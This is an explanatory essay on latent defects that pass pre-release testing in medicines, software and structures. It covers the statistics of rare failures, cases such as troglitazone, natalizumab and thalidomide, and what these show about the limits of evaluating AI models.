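# Latent defects that evaded pre-release testing in drugs, software and engineering, and what they show about testing AI

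## What a latent defect is and how testing can miss it

A latent defect is a fault that is present in a product at release but has not yet caused an observed failure. The law of sale uses the term for a fault in a house or other property that a reasonably thorough inspection before the purchase could not have revealed. Similarly, a drug may harm only a kind of patient whom no trial enrolled, and a metal aircraft joint may crack only after tens of thousands of flights. The condition that turns a latent defect into a failure is called its trigger. Until the trigger occurs, the defective product works as well as a sound one, so it can pass its tests.

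Pre-release testing includes every trial, test and evaluation done before general use. Manufacturers and regulators rely heavily on it, as do the companies that build AI systems, which test a model, release it, watch for problems and correct them. People in drug development, software and structural engineering have long asked how much such testing can establish, and the long record of failures in those fields provides evidence for an answer.

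### Fault, error and failure

The most careful vocabulary for describing latent defects comes from dependability engineering, the branch of computing that studies when people can justifiably rely on a system. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) set out a causal chain from fault to error to failure. A fault is something wrong inside the system or something harmful acting on it from outside. It may produce an error, meaning that part of the system's internal state is wrong. A failure occurs when the error reaches users, so that the service they receive departs from correct service. A fault that is producing no error is dormant, and the input that makes it active is its "activation pattern", or trigger.

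For example, a program might run the sign outside a car park with 300 spaces. It adds one for every car that enters, subtracts one for every car that leaves, and stores the count in a single byte of memory, which can hold only whole numbers from 0 to 255. The fault is the use of a single byte. It has no effect on most days, because there are never more than 255 cars inside. When a 256th car drives in, the count rolls over from 255 to 0, and the memory now contains an error. The failure occurs when the sign shows 300 free spaces instead of 44.

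The chain can also stop partway. If one car leaves before the sign next reads the count, subtracting one wraps the byte from 0 back to 255, which is the correct count, and nobody notices the error. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors end this way, because the program overwrites the bad value or never needs it, or because redundancy in the system compensates for it. So a defect can be active during a test without showing up in the results.

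"Dormant" and "latent" are near neighbours, and some authors treat them as synonyms. *Resilience Design Patterns* (2016), for instance, defines a latent fault as any dormant fault, such as incorrect code that lies outside the path the program actually executes. The definition of a latent defect above is a little wider, because it depends on what people have observed. The car park's fault has been active every time the 256th car came in, but it stays latent until somebody notices the sign and reports it. (The word "error" needs some care too. The IEEE's software glossary, according to *The landscape of software failure cause models* (2016), uses it for what Avižienis and colleagues call a fault, and software testers often use it for the human mistake that put the fault there. Accident theorists, for their part, speak of latent conditions, which are weaknesses in an organisation rather than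 in its product.)

### What developers test before release

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, requires animal and toxicity data before anyone gives a new drug to people. Three phases of human trials follow, and the FDA's *Step 3: Clinical Research* gives their typical sizes. Phase 1 enrolls 20 to 100 people, many of them healthy volunteers, and lasts several months. Researchers use it to find out how much of the drug the body tolerates and what its immediate side effects are. Phase 2 enrolls up to several hundred patients and lasts from several months to two years. Phase 3 enrolls 300 to 3,000 patients, lasts one to four years, and supplies most of the safety data. About 70% of drugs pass from Phase 1 to Phase 2, 33% pass from Phase 2 to Phase 3, and 25 to 30% move on from Phase 3, so about 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1 get through all three. Some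 drugs may drop out because they don't work rather than because they do harm.

Software testing goes from the parts to the whole. *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), the syllabus of ISTQB, an international certification body for software testers, starts with unit tests, in which developers run each component by itself. Integration tests then exercise the connections between components, system tests exercise the complete product, and acceptance tests check whether it meets its users' needs, ideally with those users doing the testing. These tests all run the program, so they can expose a fault only by triggering it. Reviewers can also read the code and find a fault without triggering it, provided they recognise it. A reader might spot the single byte in the car-park program even when the car park is empty. ISTQB recommends reading the code for paths through a program that rarely execute.

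Structural engineers distinguish how strong a structure is when tested from how well it endures repeated loads. A proof test loads the hardware that will go into service beyond the greatest load it is expected to meet, but not enough to deform it permanently. NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) prescribes proof tests on every flight unit whose strength depends on workmanship, because a unit with a sound design can still have a bad weld. But a single high load reveals little about fatigue, the irreversible damage that builds up in a material under repeated loads, each of which may be harmless by itself.

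So manufacturers also put an airframe in a rig and apply the loads of flight after flight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, gives detailed guidance in *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011). The rig typically applies a sequence of loads representing a tenth of the aircraft's expected life, then repeats it. The FAA recommends continuing the test for at least twice as long as the manufacturer wants the aircraft to operate, because engineers treat the life of a single test article as the average for the type. If the test covered only one working life, a good part of the fleet could still crack before reaching that age.

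For an AI model, the corresponding step is an evaluation. The developer chooses a set of inputs, such as exam questions, programming tasks or requests for help with a crime, runs the model on them and scores the outputs. The scoring may rely on an answer key, an automatic check or the judgement of a person or another model. Avižienis and colleagues use the term "oracle problem" for the difficulty of deciding whether an output is right. For ordinary software, the specification usually defines the right output. No specification states the right response to every piece of text a member of the public might type, so the evaluators of a language model have to decide much of what counts as right themselves.

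### The cycle of testing and correction

Tests improve a product only through what people do with the failures. When a software test fails, a developer reproduces the failure, traces it to a defect and fixes the defect. Testers then repeat the failed test to confirm the repair, and rerun older tests to see whether the repair broke something else. Aircraft builders do much the same. AFGROW's *Evaluation and Interpretation of Test Results*, part of a handbook on damage tolerance, describes a procedure in which engineers analyse each crack that appears in the test programme, find its specific cause and build a remedy into the production aircraft. At the end they take the test article apart to look for cracks that nobody had seen. Repeating this cycle many times is called iterative testing, and it is a large part of why aircraft and software work as well as they do.

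The loop depends on somebody observing the failure while there is still time to correct it. This condition can fail at more than one point.

For testing to reveal a defect, the failure it causes has to be visible and preferably repeatable, because a developer who cannot reproduce a failure has very little to diagnose. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault "elusive" when engineers cannot reliably reproduce it, and they judge that most of the development faults left in large, complex software are elusive.

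Correction also has to be possible. Avižienis and colleagues give the hardware of a deep-space probe as an example of a closed system, one that nobody can practically repair once it is in use. Drug defects can be only partly corrected, because a company can withdraw a drug within days, but withdrawal doesn't help the patients it has already injured. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm the drug does before anyone clearly observes it.

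Aviation has found ways to catch defects before they cause harm. US rules, in the copy at omb.report, allow the FAA to certify an aircraft type before its full-scale fatigue test is complete. This is defensible as long as the test airframe accumulates flights faster than any aircraft in service, because cracks should then appear on the ground first. Another way is to repeat the test during service. The F-111, an American strike aircraft, had steel wing fittings that might contain forging flaws, and fatigue could make those flaws grow. According to AFGROW, the wings were therefore proof-tested again after every 1,000 hours of flight by bending them upward at −40°F, so that a dangerous crack would break the wing in the test instead of in the air.

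### Four ways for a defective product to pass

Researchers planning a drug trial must decide, among other things, who may take part, how many people to enrol, how long the study will last and what to assess. The FDA lists these as ordinary design decisions. Each can also let a harmful drug through, and all four have equivalents in the testing of software and structures.

The trigger may lie outside the conditions that the testers tried. A tester who sends 50 cars through the car park will never see the count roll over, even after repeating the same test a thousand times. Drug trials have entry criteria, but doctors later prescribe the drugs to people who would not have met them. The Merck Manual, a medical reference work, gives this difference as one reason to keep watching a drug after approval. The match between test conditions and real ones is called coverage. Avižienis and colleagues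 doubt that it can be measured precisely, because that would take more knowledge of the technology and its future use than anyone can generally get. Harsher tests do not always solve the problem. The FAA warns that loads above those of normal service can make metal yield at the tip of an existing crack, which may slow the crack or stop it for a time. An overly harsh test can therefore make a structure look more durable than it is.

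A defect can also escape testing when its trigger lies inside the tested range but does not turn up. If a side effect affects one patient in 50,000, a trial of 3,000 people of the right kind will probably contain no case of it. Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high a rate a clean result still leaves open. Elusive software faults can be missed in the same way, because they are triggered by unusual combinations of the program's state and its input. More testing of the same sort helps here, unlike when the tested range is wrong, but the amount needed can be impractical. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers as input has about 18 billion billion possible pairs, and a machine that checked a billion pairs a second would need nearly 600 years to test them all.

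Testing can also miss a defect because its effect is delayed. The trigger may occur on the first day of a test and the effect may appear only after the test ends. *A Survey of Linguistic Structures for Application-level Fault-Tolerance* (2015) uses the term fault latency for the time between when a fault occurs and when the resulting error appears, which can easily be longer than the test schedule. Some programs slowly use up memory or accumulate rounding errors until they fail, and some drugs cause harm over a longer period than a Phase 3 trial lasts. Testers can sometimes speed up the damage, as the fatigue rig does by applying loads without waiting for real flights. This works for damage that depends on the number of loads. Corrosion is harder to speed up, and for environmental damage the FAA relies mainly on comparison with what has worked on earlier aircraft.

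The remaining possibility is that the effect occurred during testing, but nobody measured it, or somebody saw it and did not believe it. Suppose the tester does send in 256 cars, sees the sign show 300 free spaces, blames a dirty sensor at the gate and restarts the program once all the cars have left. The sign now correctly shows 300 free spaces because the car park is empty, and the tester reports no defect. Maintenance engineers use the label "no fault found" for a unit that comes in after a complaint, works properly on the bench and goes back into service unrepaired. Sometimes the complaint was mistaken, and sometimes the fault was hard to detect. ISTQB also points out that confirmation bias makes unwelcome results hard to accept, and that people tend to blame whoever brings bad news.

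A defect that appears in a test but is not believed was not truly hidden. The test triggered the failure, and the people responsible for the product did not act on it. An effect that nobody measured is a more borderline case, since no record of it existed, but one more blood test or question to the patients in the same trial would have produced one. In the other three situations, examining the results more closely would not have helped, because the effect did not occur during the test.

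The fact that a product passed its tests therefore settles very little if it later did harm. In each case, we need to establish what evidence existed before release, who had it, and whether they had a decent reason at the time to set it aside. Judging their reasons fairly means remembering that test programmes produce many odd results, most of which come to nothing, and that the one that mattered is far easier to pick out after the disaster. The answer changes the remedy. If the evidence existed, the product needed people who were willing and obliged to act on it, and more tests of the same kind might only have given them more to discount. Careful and honest testers would also have released the product if there was no such evidence.

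## Why rare failures escape tests of ordinary size

A test can cover the right conditions, last long enough and measure the right things, and still miss a harm because the harm is rare. The chance of missing it depends mostly on how rare the harm is and how large the test is. The same arithmetic applies to patients in a drug trial, hours of operation of a flight computer and miles driven by a driverless car.

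### The rule of three

Suppose each patient who takes a drug has the same probability p of suffering liver failure, independently of the other patients. Each patient then has probability 1 − p of avoiding it, so the probability that a trial of n patients shows no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a drug harms 1 patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has a 74% chance of showing no case, because 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.74. With 10,000 patients, the chance of seeing no case is still 37%. Trials of that size average one case, but some have two or three and others have none. For a 95% chance of at least one case, the chance of none has to fall to 5%. Solving 0.9999ⁿ = 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999, or about 30,000 patients.

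The same calculation gives a general rule. When p is small, the chance of seeing no cases, (1 − p)ⁿ, is very close to e^(−np), which equals 0.05 when np is 2.996, or about 3. So researchers need about 3/p patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If n patients have taken the drug and none has been harmed, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing no harm would have been less than 5%.

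| Patients, none harmed | 95% upper bound on the rate | Chance of missing a harm to 1 in 1,000 | Chance of missing a harm to 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 33 | 90% | 99% |
| 1,500 | 1 in 500 | 22% | 86% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 74% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | practically nil | 5% |

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons, who often read reports of operations with no complications. They credited it to the statistician Hanley and applied it to series of more than 30 patients, because the approximation is poor for very small series. A surgeon who has done a new operation 50 times without a death can only rule out death rates above about 6%.

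The bound is an upper limit on the risk, and treating it as an estimate leads to mistakes. Suppose surgeons have done another operation 1,000 times with 10 deaths, a rate of 1%. Anyone who compares that 1% with the 6% bound will prefer this operation to the one that has killed nobody. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing estimates and bounds like this, and adds that combining several such bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* says that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and that analysts should use whatever else they know about the risk, such as the record of similar drugs. That is sensible when they know something relevant.

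The rule can also understate how many patients are needed, because it gives the number needed to see one case. One case may not persuade anybody that the drug caused the harm, since people fall ill for many reasons. A 95% chance of seeing at least three cases of a 1-in-10,000 harm takes about 63,000 patients.

### When the harm is already common

Some harms are hard to notice because they are already common. Many older patients have heart attacks whatever drugs they take, so a drug that causes more of them only raises the rate. Suppose 1% of a certain group would have a heart attack within a year anyway, and a drug raises this to 1.5%. In a year-long trial that gives the drug to 1,500 people from this group, about 22 would have heart attacks instead of 15. Even if the drug had no effect, there would be 22 or more about one time in twenty by chance. Without a comparison group, researchers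 also would not know to expect 15.

So researchers need a second group that doesn't take the drug, and both groups must be large enough for the difference to show through the noise. If each group has n people and the true rates are p₁ and p₂, the observed difference between the rates scatters around the true one with a standard error of √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n). By convention, researchers take a difference seriously when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which chance alone achieves 5% of the time. To have an 80% chance of clearing that threshold, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in all. Setting p₂ − p₁ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

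n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

With rates of 1% and 1.5%, n is about 7,700 people per group, so the trial needs roughly 15,500 altogether. It would need only 2,300 per group if the drug doubled the rate to 2%.

The drug in this example gives an extra heart attack to 1 patient in 200. If it gave 1 patient in 200 a disease that nobody otherwise gets, a trial of 600 would very probably reveal it. Because heart attacks also happen without the drug, the trial needs to be about 25 times as large. A million users would suffer 5,000 extra heart attacks a year, whereas a liver failure that strikes 1 in 10,000 would injure 100 of them. A harm that resembles a common illness can therefore be harder to recognise than a rare one, even when it is worse for the public.

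### What drug companies test before approval

Regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on how many people should take a drug before approval. Their standard is guideline E1 of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), reproduced in the European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995). The guideline covers drugs for the long-term treatment of conditions that do not threaten life. About 1,500 people in total should have taken the drug, 300 to 600 of them for six months and 100 for a year.

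Under the guideline, regulators expect the trials to give a good picture of harms that affect about 1% of patients within three months, but not of harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000. If none of the 100 patients who take the drug for a year has a serious reaction, the true one-year rate is probably no more than 3%, by the rule of three used in the guideline. A drug that seriously injured 1 in 40 of its users within a year would still have an 8% chance of causing no serious reactions in 100 patients.

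The regulators stopped there because, on the information they had, most adverse reactions first appear within a few months of starting treatment. But they said a company may need a larger study if animal tests or related drugs suggest a delayed harm, if the benefit is small, or if many healthy people will take the drug. If the drug might add to an illness that is already common among its patients, the trials may need enough people to detect a specified increase, as in the two-group calculation above. This approach works best when someone suspects the particular harm in advance.

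*Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) reports how many people had received each of 498 new medicines before the European Union approved it between 2011 and 2023. The median was 1,787 for ordinary medicines and 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. Vaccines, which healthy people take, had a median of 9,772. By the rule of three, a harm that never appeared before approval could still affect about 1 patient in 600 for the typical ordinary medicine and 1 in 110 for the typical orphan medicine.

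Of the 154 ordinary medicines for chronic use, Bouwman and colleagues found that 54% met the six-month criterion. The true share may be higher, because the public assessment reports gave no six-month figure for another 37%. (They also take the guideline's total as 1,000 people, where its text has about 1,500.) There is a clearer downward trend in the number of people studied, with the median for all new medicines falling from roughly 1,900 in 2011 to below 900 in most years from 2017. A small trial may be reasonable for a cancer drug or a rare disease, where patients die waiting and there may be few to enrol. But it leaves doctors to discover more of the rare harms once the drug is on sale, through reporting systems.

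### Troglitazone and natalizumab

The FDA approved troglitazone, a drug for type 2 diabetes, in January 1997. About 2,500 people had taken it in trials and none had suffered liver failure, which put the upper bound on the rate of liver failure at about 1 in 800. Reports of liver failure arrived within the year. Its British seller withdrew it that December, and it left the American market in March 2000. By then nearly two million Americans had taken it and the FDA had received about 90 reports of liver failure, or about 1 per 20,000 users. Doctors report only a fraction of the reactions they see, so the true rate was probably higher. At the reported rate, a trial of 2,500 people had an 88% chance of finding no cases.

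The troglitazone trials were too small to show liver failure, but they did show signs of liver damage. Watkins and Whitcomb reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1998 that 1.9% of trial patients on the drug had liver enzymes at more than three times the normal limit, against 0.6% of those on placebo. Such rises indicate damage to liver cells, but they also occur with drugs that hardly ever cause liver failure. The reviewers therefore had grounds for concern but no direct evidence of how many patients would develop liver failure.

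The makers of natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, suspended sales in February 2005, three months after the FDA approved it, because two trial patients had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that is often fatal. Yousry and colleagues then examined 3,116 people who had received the drug in trials for an average of about 18 months, and in 2006 they reported three cases in all, or roughly 1 in 1,000. The FDA allowed the drug back on sale that June under a restricted programme. Two cases were enough to stop sales because PML is almost unknown in people with multiple sclerosis who have not taken such drugs, whereas two extra heart attacks would have passed unnoticed.

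At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a group of 3,000 people should contain a case, and this one did before approval. The third patient had received natalizumab in a trial for Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, and had died in December 2003. His doctors had diagnosed a brain tumour, and pathologists recognised PML only when they looked again in 2005. The trial programme was therefore just about large enough to detect this harm, but missed it because one case on its own looked like another disease.

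### A billion hours without a failure

Engineers of critical systems often need much lower failure rates than drug regulators do. For airliners, a fault that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not occur in the whole working life of an aircraft type. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts that life at a hundred million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the permitted rate is around one failure in a billion hours.

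Software can have a failure rate even though it doesn't wear out and its faults are there from the first day. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, attribute the randomness of its failures to the inputs it receives from the outside world. If p is the chance that the program mishandles the next input, the chance of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for drug trials, with inputs in place of patients. For a program that receives K inputs an hour and runs for t hours, this chance is very nearly 1 − e^(−Ktp).

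Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in ten billion hours. A tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years. Butler and Finelli note that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten.

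In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate how much a tester can conclude from a long run without a failure. They use Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence arrives. For an observer who starts with no information, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 100 is 91%, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another million is about one in a thousand. A system would need to run for a billion hours without failing before it had an even chance of running for another billion.

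Faster computers have eased part of this problem. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which revisits their earlier paper, accept that engineers can now simulate enormous amounts of testing. But engineers must then trust the simulator and the program that checks the results. If either has a one-in-a-million flaw, a billion simulated hours are much weaker evidence than they appear to be. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set any fixed limit on what testing can establish, since that depends on the system, the budget and the confidence required.

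Speeding up the tests helps most when the system rarely receives input. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could demonstrate the same reliability in 16 days. An emergency shutdown system in a power station is somewhat like this. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that speed saves no time.

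### Fixing faults as they appear

The discussion so far applies to a product that stays the same throughout the test. In iterative testing, each fix should make the product more reliable, and statisticians have built "reliability growth models" to predict how much it will improve.

Littlewood and Strigini used a model to predict failures in a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and fixes, the system had run for 6,380 units of time, and the model predicted an average of 289 units until the next failure. After 130 failures, the system had run for 74,364 units and the prediction had risen to 1,054. Reliability had more than tripled, but this took nearly twelve times as much running time. This is because the faults that cause failures most often turn up first and developers remove them, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it improves reliability less.

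Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, in which one program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach airliner standards once developers had removed 23 faults, but finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the corresponding time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

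There is evidence that real products contain many such faults. Adams, of IBM, studied faults in large IBM systems in 1984. Littlewood and Strigini report from his data that about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. No test could be expected to find such a fault. But customers do a great deal of testing by using the program. If 1,000 of them run it all the time, one of them will meet a given fault about every five years, and if the program contains 1,000 such faults, there will be about 200 failures a year.

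Developers don't necessarily need to find and fix every rare fault. Adams concluded that most of the benefit came from removing a relatively small number of frequent faults early in a program's life, and that the typical user of code that had been in use for a long time did better to wait for a problem than to install every available fix, because fixes introduce errors of their own. Littlewood and Strigini argue that in critical systems, nobody can know in advance the most damage a bad fix might do, so developers have to build up confidence in the repaired program with another long run.

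Another approach is to write several versions of a program and use the majority's answer. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two of them will fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. But programs do not fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence allowed. Some inputs are hard for every programmer, so several versions fail on them together. Testing cannot easily settle whether a particular set of versions is better than a single version, because simultaneous failures are the rare events that a test of ordinary size misses.

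### Driverless cars

A little over 10 people die per billion miles driven on American roads. If a driverless car were exactly as safe, its developers would need about 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence, using the rule of three. Kalra and Paddock published this figure in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. A fleet of 100 cars travelling day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to drive that far. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise requires data on nearly a hundred deaths.

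Since then, driverless cars have accumulated miles much faster than a test fleet of 100 could. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. By its own comparison, its cars had about 80% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is strong evidence about injuries, which are frequent enough to count, but much weaker evidence about deaths. Average human drivers would cause only one or two deaths in 127 million miles, and would have a 25% chance of causing none.

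Kalra and Paddock's calculation also assumes that the car stays the same. Developers keep changing the software, and if an update alters how the car behaves, some of the earlier miles don't show how safe the updated car is. Being as safe as human drivers may not be enough either. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the public may demand cars 100 or 1,000 times safer. They quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought that even a tenfold reduction in German road deaths would be a disaster if driverless cars caused the remaining 320. Showing that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers would take a clean run of 27.5 billion miles.

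### What evidence about the design can add

These calculations assume no prior knowledge of the system, but aircraft engineers know how their system works and have reviewed it for years. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that this knowledge makes certification possible, and that testing then needs to establish much less.

Bloomfield and Rushby use conservative Bayesian inference. Suppose the design work justifies 95% confidence that a system contains no faults of the relevant kind. If it then runs for n hours without failing, they say, engineers can expect it to run for about another 10n. Assume that if the system is faulty, it has whatever failure rate makes this prediction worst. After n hours without failure, its chance of surviving another 10n is still about 96%, compared with 9% for an observer who started with no knowledge of the system. But the 95% confidence already implied at least a 95%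 chance before the test started. Nearly all the assurance therefore comes from the design evidence, and if that confidence is misplaced, the test does little to correct it.

The approach makes a staged release more reasonable. An aircraft type may need a billion hours without catastrophe over its whole life, but only a few aircraft fly in the first year, perhaps for 100,000 hours between them. With the tenfold credit, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to begin, and each year's experience then supports the next year's flying. Koopman, who studies the safety of driverless cars, objects to this "bootstrapping" when it rests only on tests and accumulating experience, though Bloomfield and Rushby say that he accepts it when there is justified prior confidence. Staged release exposes the first passengers to a higher estimated risk. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is ethical if the early risk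 is tolerable in itself. That is right, but somebody has to establish that the risk is tolerable before there is any operating experience.

Experience in service also brings some failures, which can help by revealing faults to repair. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that prior testing cannot bring the bound low enough for aircraft software. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a model of his in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if the aircraft keep flying meanwhile and some repairs are imperfect. This approach requires operators to report every incident, investigators to look into each one, and the early failures to be survivable.

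Bloomfield and Rushby require engineers to use design evidence to show that they have identified the hazards, that the specification deals with them, that the program meets the specification, and that anything else in the program is harmless. The engineers must also show that the future will resemble the past, which means accounting for software updates, new surroundings and anything that builds up inside the system over time.

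Past success with a development method is weak evidence that the next product will be reliable, unless the record is long. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 95% takes 18 successes in a row, each on a problem similar to the new one and with a product that really did meet the standard. Few methods have such a record. In a 2025 talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini observed that expensive analyses claiming that accidents are improbable enough are "so often wrong", and not because anyone was dishonest. The good record of airliners is a fair reason to trust the way they are built, but little reason to trust a new industry that adopts the same approach.

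Bloomfield and Rushby do not think anyone can currently supply this evidence for AI. A model learns its behaviour from examples, and its inner workings are too opaque to support a claim that it has no dangerous faults. Without that claim, the tenfold credit does not apply. If a model answers 10,000 test prompts without a serious failure, and the prompts are a fair sample of what users will type, the failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000. At 100 million prompts a day, that would mean 30,000 serious failures. Forecasts of rare AI behaviour may narrow the range of possible rates, but for critical uses Bloomfield and Rushby would rather surround the model with simpler components that engineers can analyse, so that safety depends less on the model being right.

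## Thalidomide and patients absent from the tests

The rule of three works only if the people in a trial resemble the people who will later take the drug. A trial of 30,000 men provides no evidence about a drug's effects in pregnancy. Thalidomide, a sedative that the West German company Chemie Grünenthal launched in October 1957, is the best-known example of the harm such a gap can cause. Grünenthal recommended it to pregnant women without testing it in pregnancy, and it caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 children.

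### What Grünenthal tested

Two Grünenthal researchers, Herbert Keller and Wilhelm Kunz, synthesised thalidomide in the spring of 1954, as Frank, Groß and Biermanns recount in *Before thalidomide* (2026). The company wanted new antibiotics. Thalidomide was not one, so Grünenthal looked for other uses and found that it put about 60% of patients to sleep, according to Rodríguez-Pérez and Rape in *Unlocking a dark past* (2018).

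Many sleeping pills of the 1950s were barbiturates, which can kill people who take too many, so an obvious question about a new sedative was how large a dose would kill an animal. Mice and rats tolerated very high doses of thalidomide, which was fair evidence that an overdose would not kill a person. But Grünenthal treated it as evidence that the drug was safe in general. Its 1956 leaflets already advocated use by pregnant women, according to *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil*. A November 1958 advertisement in *The Lancet*, quoted in The New York Review of Books, claimed "no known toxicity".

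Even leaving pregnancy aside, the rodent evidence was weaker than it looked. Rodríguez-Pérez and Rape point out that thalidomide did not put mice and rats to sleep, and an animal that doesn't respond to a drug's main effect is a doubtful guide to its side effects. The Brazilian review, however, says that the animal tests did show sedation. Perhaps the animals became calmer without falling asleep. Grünenthal also published no measurements of how much thalidomide reached the animals' blood or tissues. The drug barely dissolves in water, and a rat can survive a huge dose if most of it stays in the gut. *The History of Thalidomide* attributes the drug's low toxicity to poor absorption.

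The published evidence from patients was thin too. A doctor named Jung reported giving 300 people 25 to 200 mg of thalidomide three times a day, but he had no placebo group and did not say how long they took it. He reported normal blood counts in 20 patients over four weeks and normal liver tests in 20 others who had enlarged livers, but gave no figures. *The History of Thalidomide* calls the preclinical tests "superficial" and says there is no doubt that Grünenthal never gave the drug to pregnant animals before patients used it.

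Frank and colleagues add that Heinrich Mückter, the head of research, received at least 1% of the profits on the company's products, which came to more than 1.9 million Deutschmarks between 1951 and 1961. That gave him a motive to read weak results favourably, although it doesn't prove that he did.

### How doctors discovered the harm

Thalidomide first went on sale in late 1956 in Grippex, a cold remedy, and in 1957 as the sedative Contergan, which Germans could buy without a prescription. Companies eventually sold thalidomide in 46 countries.

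The first harm that doctors recognised was nerve damage in adults. Leslie Florence, a British doctor, described it in a letter to the *British Medical Journal* in December 1960. His patients had taken the drug for eight months to two years. They complained of tingling that began in the feet and spread to the hands, cold and pale toes, cramps at night and occasional unsteadiness. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* reports that the symptoms subsided once the patients stopped taking it. Grünenthal's published tests would not have revealed the nerve damage, because the only stated observation period was four weeks.

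The birth defects were more conspicuous but took longer to trace. Many of the children had phocomelia, in which the long bones of a limb are short or missing and the hand or foot grows close to the trunk. It is normally so rare that a doctor who saw several cases in a year knew something was wrong, but not what was causing it. In 1958 a German paediatrician blamed nuclear weapons tests, and a pathologist who led a government-prompted research project blamed mothers' diet and behaviour instead. West Germany also had poor statistics on malformations. The Nazis had used compulsory registers to select disabled people for murder, and postwar officials were reluctant to keep anything similar.

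Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, found that 41 of 46 mothers of affected babies had taken thalidomide in early pregnancy. Because the drug was very popular, that number means little without a comparison. Even if one pregnant woman in ten had been taking it, 46 mothers chosen at random would have included only about five users. Some of the five mothers who did not report taking thalidomide may have taken it unknowingly. Understanding Animal Research's *Sixty years on* notes that women who took Grippex did not know it contained the drug.

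Lenz presented his findings at a conference in Düsseldorf on 18 November 1961, and Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide in West Germany later that month. In Sydney, the midwife Pat Sparrow and the obstetrician William McBride had independently reached the same suspicion, and their hospital stopped prescribing the drug to pregnant women in June 1961. McBride asked a professor of pharmacology to test it in animals, but the professor refused. *The Lancet* published McBride's letter that December.

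The epidemic ended about eight months after the withdrawals, just when the last babies exposed in early pregnancy would have been due. That timing is hard to explain by fallout or diet.

Nobody knows exactly how many children thalidomide harmed. Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, puts the number at over 10,000, not counting miscarriages, and gives a death rate of up to 40% among babies with severe damage. The drug could harm almost any organ, including the eyes, ears, heart and kidneys. Doctors based their diagnostic criteria on the worst cases, so they may have overlooked children with milder damage.

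### Frances Kelsey's review

In September 1960, the William S. Merrell Company asked the FDA for permission to sell thalidomide in the United States. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had just joined the agency. She judged the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more. Her first specific worry was the nerve damage in adults, which she learned of from Florence's letter. She then asked what a drug that could injure an adult's nerves might do to a fetus. During the 1940s she had studied how pregnant rabbits and their fetuses handle quinine, so she had good reason to think that drugs could reach a fetus.

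Kelsey refused to treat missing evidence as reassuring, although she did not predict the malformations. Such caution can protect patients from harms that nobody has thought of. The application was still pending when Lenz spoke in Düsseldorf, and Merrell withdrew it on 8 March 1962.

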